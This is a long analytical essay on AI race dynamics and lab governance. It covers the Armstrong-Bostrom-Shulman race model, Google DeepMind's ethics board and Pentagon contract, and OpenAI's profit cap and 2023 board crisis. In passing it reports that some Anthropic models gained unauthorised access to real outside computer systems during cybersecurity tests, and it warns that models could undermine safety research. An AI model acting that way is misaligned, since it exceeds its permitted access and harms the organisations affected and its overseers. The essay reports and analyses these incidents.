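| The firm is worth $1.5 trillion | $3bn | $7.5bn | $50bn | Yes |
| It is worth $1.5 trillion and loses three times as much by waiting | $9bn | $7.5bn | $50bn | No |

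If waiting still costs $3 billion, any firm worth more than $600 billion would wait. Both leading companies are worth more than that. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic's offer price in November implied about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). But a bigger firm usually has more sales to lose by waiting. In this example, a firm waits only if waiting costs less than 0.5% of its value, so growth alone doesn't make it more careful.

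Making the firm liable for the damage would not change its decision, because it cannot pay more than it has. Requiring it to insure against more than $100 billion of damage to others would lead it to wait if premiums tracked the risk, because waiting would lower its premiums. But Anthropic's warning about insurers suggests that insurance close to the scale of the harm may not exist.

The example may also overstate the case for waiting. Customers go without a better model for 60 days, and if that model would have sped up medical research, they could lose much more than $3 billion. One firm's delay also removes less of the risk if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model.

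The calculation treats the firm as caring only about money, but its managers and staff would also live through the accident or die in it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so its directors may count some of the $50 billion, and its unusual share structure gives ordinary investors little power to stop them. But the share price won't push them to do so, because investors have little reason to mark a share down for a disaster after which nobody could collect on it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the related question of how a listing document could handle the possibility of ending civilisation.

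### A model of the race

How much a firm loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do, and their choices depend on the firm's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

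The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, so it scores 0.3 (1.2 minus 0.9). Its rival has a capability of 0.8 but chooses a safety level of 0.3, so it scores 0.5. The less capable and less careful team wins, and there is a 70% chance of disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

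In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting an equally careful rival win, where s is the safety level and e is the hostility between teams. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n). If that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more hostility mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because the race then depends more on capability and cutting safety gains less. As µ approaches zero, so does the safety level.

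With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. If everyone's capability is known, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how safe it can be. When the teams are fully hostile to each other, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would have reason to cut its own safety and overtake it.

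These patterns have exceptions. When skill matters little and hostility is low, the risk can be lower if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10 and full hostility, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

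Racing is bad for the teams themselves. When two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, their average payoff is about 0.29. If both chose complete safety, the more capable team would still win and the average would be 0.5. Both would gain from an agreement to be safe, but neither has a reason to keep it if the other doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks gives a team little advantage.

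*Racing to the Precipice* (2013) judged AI teams to be close to the safest case in its model, in which no team knows how capable any team is, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which route would work. Rival companies now compare their models on public tests within days of release, which moves them towards the most dangerous case, in which every team knows how capable all the others are. Secrecy isn't an easy cure, because it makes trust and agreements harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks.

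The model leaves out customers, regulators and harm to the public. It has one race with one prize, so no team earns money along the way or learns from a small accident. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, whereas much real safety work also improves the product, as a reader pointed out in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Only the teams' payoffs count, and each team loses everything in a disaster. The teams take these risks anyway, so including harm to the public would further widen the gap between their interests and everyone's.

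There is some evidence that people behave roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is a weak guide to how a board of directors would act, but the finding fits the worry that a company losing ground is more likely to develop AI unsafely.

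*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, because it raises the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. This contradicts the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. If the argument is right, better judgment could slow a race even without a treaty. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model already consider their own risk of disaster, and they still take fewer safety precautions when winning matters enough to them.

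### The case for selling AI anyway

The companies have several replies, and some of them concern exactly what the race model leaves out.

Sales can pay for safety research. Researchers need frontier models to study the dangers of such models, and few donors could afford to fund one. The models also help with the research itself. Anthropic says its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. OpenAI says it will use much of its foundation's resources to help society cope with new risks, such as engineered pathogens.

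The revenue that pays for safety work also pays for the next, more dangerous model. It helps safety only if precautions improve faster than the dangers grow, and Anthropic warns its investors that the dangers may grow faster. It also warns that models used in safety research could undermine it if they behave badly. OpenAI's sales don't yet cover its costs, so investors are paying for part of its safety work and will want a return.

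OpenAI also argues that releasing models in stages reveals things that tests miss. It calls this "iterative deployment" and traces it to GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was nervous about publishing GPT-2's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it, but now regards that worry as misplaced. It argues more broadly that society needs time to understand and adapt to each new level of ability, and cannot do so if the models stay in the laboratory.

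This argument is good when harms start small and the company can reverse them, as when a chatbot gives bad advice, but much weaker when a harm is catastrophic the first time. GPT-2 shows that a company can be too cautious about a weak model, but that is little evidence about a strong one. Tests before release also find serious problems. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Releasing a model in stages helps only if the company has enough time between stages to learn something, and competition takes that time away. A company could learn a good deal from a limited trial without selling the model to everyone.

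A reputation for care should also win customers, since a bank doesn't want an AI agent that deletes its records. Anthropic, which is known for its focus on safety, overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in spring 2026 and had about 250 customers paying more than $10 million a year by that September. But Landymore credits its success with corporate customers to its coding tools, and the sales figures don't show how much its reputation for safety contributed.

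*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this reply in a model of a race between companies. They split a market in proportion to their speed, but a careless company may get caught and lose all its customers. If cutting corners doubles a company's speed, it gets two-thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. Leaving aside the costs of precautions and accidents, cutting corners stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above one in four. Customers can therefore discipline a careless company if they find out in time, but they are much less likely to notice a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

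Some customers penalize AI companies for being cautious. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still grew about twelvefold in a year, so it could afford to refuse. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might not have been able to.

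The last reply, from OpenAI's charter, is that a cautious company must be at the frontier to have influence. The race model allows a rough check of this claim. With two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42%. Adding a third team of the same kind raises it to 53%, but if the newcomer's influence halved everyone's hostility, the risk would fall to 32%. A cautious entrant can therefore make the race safer, but in this case it has to reduce hostility by about 30% to offset the risk it adds by joining.

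Critics doubt that Anthropic has had that much effect. *Two Anthropics*, an essay, points out that the company has to keep competing at something it calls dangerous, and that its plan works only if rivals copy its precautions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses it of quietly weakening its safety policy and lobbying against stricter rules. If that is accurate, the market has also influenced Anthropic.

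Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a sign that Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down but won't slow down alone. About a month later, though, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Waiting for others makes sense if pausing alone would only send customers to less careful rivals, but it also makes the company's caution depend on an agreement those rivals may never sign.

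## Google DeepMind: an AGI lab inside a listed company

DeepMind's founders funded their AGI research by selling the company to one that could afford it. Jonathan Levin, interviewing Demis Hassabis for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), described their plan as solving intelligence and then solving everything else. The founders raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a feature in the magazine *1843*. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million.

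Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power, according to *Book review*, an online discussion of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about him. The reviewer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, so selling DeepMind was not the only option. But Hassabis couldn't have known that in 2014.

### What DeepMind asked for

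The founders wanted protections as well as money, and in the year before the sale the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google's summary of reporting by *1843*, the contract prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Alex Turner, who worked on safety at the lab for more than two years, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google also promised that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes or weapons.

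For years DeepMind refused to say who sat on the ethics board or what it discussed. When The Guardian asked about it in January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* quotes Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, as saying that the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and that the companies then effectively abandoned it. If Kirsch is right, the board may already have stopped meeting when Hassabis gave that answer.

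The agreement's terms were themselves weak, at least as reporters have described them. The board's control began only once DeepMind had created AGI, so it did not cover earlier models and products or how Google organised the lab. Someone would also have had to decide whether AGI had arrived, and Google DeepMind has since published several standards that could lead to different conclusions. The promise about weapons applied from the start, so it was easier to check. It outlasted the board, but Google eventually dropped it too.

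### The bid for independence

The founders also spent years trying to make DeepMind more independent of Google. One proposal was to give it a nonprofit's legal structure, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Turner describes a plan to spin DeepMind out of Google under a semi-independent board. Google rejected the request, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

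Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its research. If DeepMind had become something like a nonprofit, Google would probably have kept funding it with much less control over the results. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because leaving would have meant losing the computing power that had attracted it to Google in 2014.

Hassabis decided to stop negotiating over structure and put the effort into "creating real trust" with Google instead. "Safety isn't about governance structures", he said in remarks that Kirsch quotes. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis, which is a reasonable worry, since a board can be badly informed or lose its nerve. But Turner points out that an executive has worse incentives, such as shares in the company and friendships with colleagues, and that outsiders can't see what the executive argued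 for. Hassabis's approach also works only while he has real influence at Google.

### The merger with Google Brain

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", Nolan reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Soon afterwards, in the TIME interview *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, Hassabis advocated "not moving fast and breaking things". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its answer to ChatGPT. Hassabis ran the combined lab, Google DeepMind.

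He organised it around "strike teams", a method he knew from making video games, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Researchers moved onto shared code and worked towards set goals. Scientists who might once have spent years on their own questions now had to finish parts of the next model in Gemini, Google's AI family. Within two and a half years, Gemini had overtaken OpenAI's models on benchmarks, and in late 2025 OpenAI declared a code red of its own.

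Google's existing business also influenced which results the lab pursued. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google neglected AI coding in summer 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. By August 2026, Google's released models trailed those of several rivals, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. The engineer had long been working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race".

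### Late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to Fortune (2025), Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to report its models' abilities and risks publicly, and to disclose whether outsiders, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing. AI companies usually publish such information in a *model card*, a document describing how they built and tested a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. The dates below come mainly from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

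| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What it disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| March | Released the model to the public as "experimental" | Nothing, as there was no model card |
| 16 April | Released a nearly identical "preview" version and a six-page model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | Updated the model card | That outside testers had taken part, without naming them |
| Late June | Published a longer report | No names |
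| 29 August | Answered lawmakers' criticism through the press | That the UK's AI Security Institute was among the testers |

In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). A spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks".

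Much of the dispute was about when a model counts as released. Google had said in May that it would publish a detailed report once it made the final version fully available. The lawmakers wanted the duty to publish to begin when the public could first use a model. Their rule makes more sense for safety, because a model can do the same harm whether or not its maker calls it experimental. Google's rule would let a company put a model into public use and publish the details weeks later.

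Google was late in telling people about the tests, but none of this is evidence that it skipped them. The summit promise carried no penalty. The problem was also not limited to labs with a listed parent. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI said was not a frontier model.

### From a ban on weapons to "any lawful" use

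In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire, according to The Next Web (2026). Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. The same year, Hassabis, Shane Legg and DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

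On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new principles without those prohibitions. According to Turner, Google now asks whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its harms. Hassabis has defended the change by saying that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out, but Google could have met many of democracies' legitimate military needs under a narrower ban. He has also told staff that nothing about the principles has changed. That is hard to accept, because anyone could hold Google to the old list, whereas the new test lets it approve any use whose benefits it judges large enough.

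Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026 to allow classified military use of its AI, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract permits use for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It includes wording that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Nolan reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that experts say this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

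A Google spokesperson said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). These limits are close to those Anthropic insisted on when it refused similar terms, but Google stated them as an opinion and signed a contract that doesn't enforce them.

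The deal is the best available test of Hassabis's belief that trust and a senior position would protect DeepMind's values. About 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose such a deal. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that suggested contract wording and a review body. Google's leaders could have overruled this body, but they would have had to tell AI staff in a yearly report that they had done so. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never told him what they thought of it. Google signed the deal about four weeks after he sent the proposal to Hassabis.

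Turner is a critic giving his own side, and he could not hear what Hassabis said in private to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Hassabis may have argued for binding limits and lost, or he may not have tried. Either way, Hassabis, the lab's most senior figure, did not secure an enforceable limit on the uses he had pledged not to support.

Google can still turn down military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a Pentagon drone-swarm programme, officially for lack of resources, though The Next Web reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. That review could work because Google knew what the programme was for. Turner argues that under the classified contract, Google can't weigh benefits against harms for uses it will never hear about.

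### A rich parent with the final say

Google's money has let DeepMind work on scientific problems without persuading investors that each one would be profitable. AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel prize in 2024. Google also depends less than its rivals on having the best model. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that for OpenAI and Anthropic, winning with their models is "pretty existential", while Google could do very well in AI without being at the frontier.

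Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because of technical trouble, and Google's leaders responded by trying to speed up. They did so even though a company in Google's position should find it relatively cheap to delay a model for safety, because the lost sales are a small share of its value. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai. Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu promised "absolute intention and velocity".

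Several DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Kavukcuoglu's memo describes the mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but no independent body can overrule Google's management to protect that mission or the lab's autonomy. Dean left Google the same day to start a public benefit corporation, in which Google will invest. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

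Google employees who objected to the Pentagon deal could not appeal to a body charged with protecting the company's mission, and had to rely on petitions and resignations. Such a body might not have stopped the deal, since OpenAI has a nonprofit board and signed a similar contract. In May 2026 a group in London began trying to form a union, which Google has declined to recognise voluntarily.

Hassabis thinks the industry is moving too fast. In a July 2026 essay, which *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* quotes, he wrote that people could solve AI's technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that they were not doing so. He proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models and could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary. He also supported Dario Amodei's September call for a slower pace.

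Others at Google have made similar points. Legg said in September that AI's abilities must not get ahead of its safety and that slowing releases was worth considering, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. James Manyika, a senior vice president, said the only race Google wanted to be in was to get the technology right. In October Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years, down from his earlier three to five, but also warned that bad regulation would be worse than none, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

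A company that slows down alone may just fall behind its rivals, so it matters whether the standards body could make them all slow down. Aaron Scher, a critic of the proposal, doubts that the body could enforce this. At first, companies would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis told staff he was giving up daily operations to have "time and space to focus on the big picture", so it is now mainly up to Pichai and Kavukcuoglu whether Gemini waits for such a review.

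## OpenAI from 2015 to 2023: a nonprofit, a profit cap and a failed dismissal

OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI outside Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

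They chose a nonprofit so that no shareholder would have a claim on the results. When OpenAI announced itself that December, it said the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Altman also planned a safety rule in the bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk had doubts about the structure before the launch and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. OpenAI (2024) published both men's emails while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so its commentary gives one side, but the emails were written as the events happened.

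### Why donations were not enough

In 2017 OpenAI was training an AI to play the video game Dota 2, which took far more computing than the founders had expected. In June, research director Ilya Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Previously, extra chips had only let Google run more experiments than a university could. Now engineers could combine hundreds of chips to run a single experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, so a lab without the chips could not do the same research.

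Sutskever wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000, which he expected to cost up to $18 million over the next year. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 was more than $10 billion.

Donors had pledged $1 billion, but the cash came slowly. Musk gave $38 million over several years, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In November 2017, according to notes kept by Greg Brockman, another founder, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that some donors named on the website had given nothing. If the $38 million and the 70% cover roughly the same period, OpenAI had received about $54 million, or 5% of the pledges. Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI needed $10 billion.

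The shortage was not yet acute. In the same notes, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not speed up the work at that point, but he worried about the years after that. In January 2018 he told Musk that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

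Personal gain also played a part. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that Brockman had asked himself in his diary what would take him to $1 billion, and that he confirmed under oath that this was a secondary motive. The founders needed investors to buy the computers they wanted, but they also stood to become very rich if they found them. Nobody can now say how much each motive mattered.

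### The fight over control

By September 2017 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that they should create a for-profit company but not on who should control it. Musk wanted most of the shares and wanted to be chief executive. DW reported that Altman testified in 2026 that Musk's early figure was 90%. Musk proposed a board on which he would fill four seats and the other three founders would fill three in total, and he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew to 16 members, and said that in his experience the decisions of a board of sensible people almost never came down to a single vote.

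Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they had started OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control because they were thinking about what their shares in the company, which did not exist yet, might earn in two or three years.

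Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He later proposed merging it into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018. In his lawsuit he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether they had. Brockman had written in November 2017 that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they set up a company three months later. OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever never made that commitment to Musk.

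### The structure of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. It worked like this:

1. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, which employed most of the staff and raised the money.
2. Investors and employees received stakes in the partnership, but those stakes did not give them control of it.
3. The partnership owed its main fiduciary duty to OpenAI's charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.
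4. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes. Those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts.
5. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed limit, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit.

In a large purple box at the start of its investment documents, OpenAI warned investors that the partnership might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and that the board could spend all the partnership's income on research. In a later version, OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

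The *profit cap* limited how much an investor could earn. OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment for the first investors, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

Until their returns reached the cap, investors had the same reason to want more profit as investors in any other company. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, as the founders expected of a company that built AGI. They wanted to prevent a few shareholders from owning most of the resulting wealth. The cap did little to discourage a rush to sell products before then.

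OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, as the forum comment *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* points out. The Microsoft figures below come from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes.

| Investment | Cap | Most the investor could receive |
|---|---|---|
| First investors, per $10 million (2019) | 100 times | $1 billion |
| Microsoft, $1 billion (2019) | 20 times | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, $2 billion (2021) | 6 times | $12 billion |
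| Microsoft, $10 billion (2023) | 6 times | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year |

The cap allowed investors larger sums over time, even though its multiples fell. If the 20% increases compounded, the last cap would double in about four years. The 2023 terms gave the nonprofit only 2% of profits until outside investors had received a total of $261 billion. Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an internal email that the first cap was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". OpenAI abandoned the cap in its 2025 restructuring, before the company had earned enough for any investor to reach it.

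In 2019 OpenAI said it would work only on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to create safe AGI before deciding how to earn a return, but it did not keep to that plan. Musk's lawyers say Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman that "sooner is best" for a paid version, and within weeks he was asking how many people had signed up, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but OpenAI could not run its models without Microsoft's money and computers.

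### Five days in November 2023

By autumn 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The directors had discussed adding a specialist in AI safety but could not agree on one. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with startup experience instead. On a board of six, the three outsiders needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman.

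On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director, with Sutskever voting in favour. It said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. It appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening.

Over the weekend after Altman's dismissal, investors and executives pressed for his return. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled in a 2025 deposition that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her position was defensible, since a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity may have to close a harmful business. But it is unlikely to have reassured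 people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever confirmed this at the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. Sutskever said he was "not excited" by the proposed merger with Anthropic, and it did not happen. Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video-streaming company Twitch.

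On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI group. Employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Besides their loyalty, the employees had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. If the employees moved to Microsoft, it might make up the loss. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure averages over $30 million per employee, although senior people would have held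 far more than most.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, where Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Microsoft, an investor without a vote, helped choose the new directors. Nadella later testified that he and colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and that Microsoft's side vetoed at least two of them, though he described this as making suggestions.

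### What the witnesses said under oath

Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, which contradicts the guess many people outside OpenAI made at the time, that a frightening research result had provoked a sudden revolt. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear. Toner likewise described a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

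McCauley confirmed in her deposition that six matters had contributed to the decision:

- The board's attempt to add an AI safety expert and other independent members had failed.
- Altman had told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and they came to believe this was untrue.
- He had not told them that a test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without a joint safety review.
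- He had not told them before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter.
- He had allegedly said that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo.
- He had falsely claimed, by McCauley's account, that she wanted Toner to leave the board.

Four of the six concern safety reviews or safety expertise. The directors complained that they could not oversee safety if the chief executive gave them wrong or incomplete information, not that a particular product was too dangerous to release. This fits the summary of a law firm's review that OpenAI published in March 2024, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety. The reviewers also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

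Altman held no shares in OpenAI, so he counted as a director without a financial interest and could vote on conflicts between investors and the mission under the 2019 rules. Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, and that the board learned this later.

The directors had lost confidence in Altman and had been gathering evidence for months. Whether he meant to deceive them is still disputed. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and blamed some of the trouble on misunderstandings. Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that Altman had been forthright with him.

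Murati supported much of the case against Altman. She said he told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But Sutskever's memo is weaker as independent evidence than its length suggests, because most or all of its screenshots came from her. Sutskever had not checked the GPT-4 Turbo story with the lawyer it concerned. He said in his deposition that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

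### The safety team's computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Because the promise covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If the total grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2%.

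Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Sutskever said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

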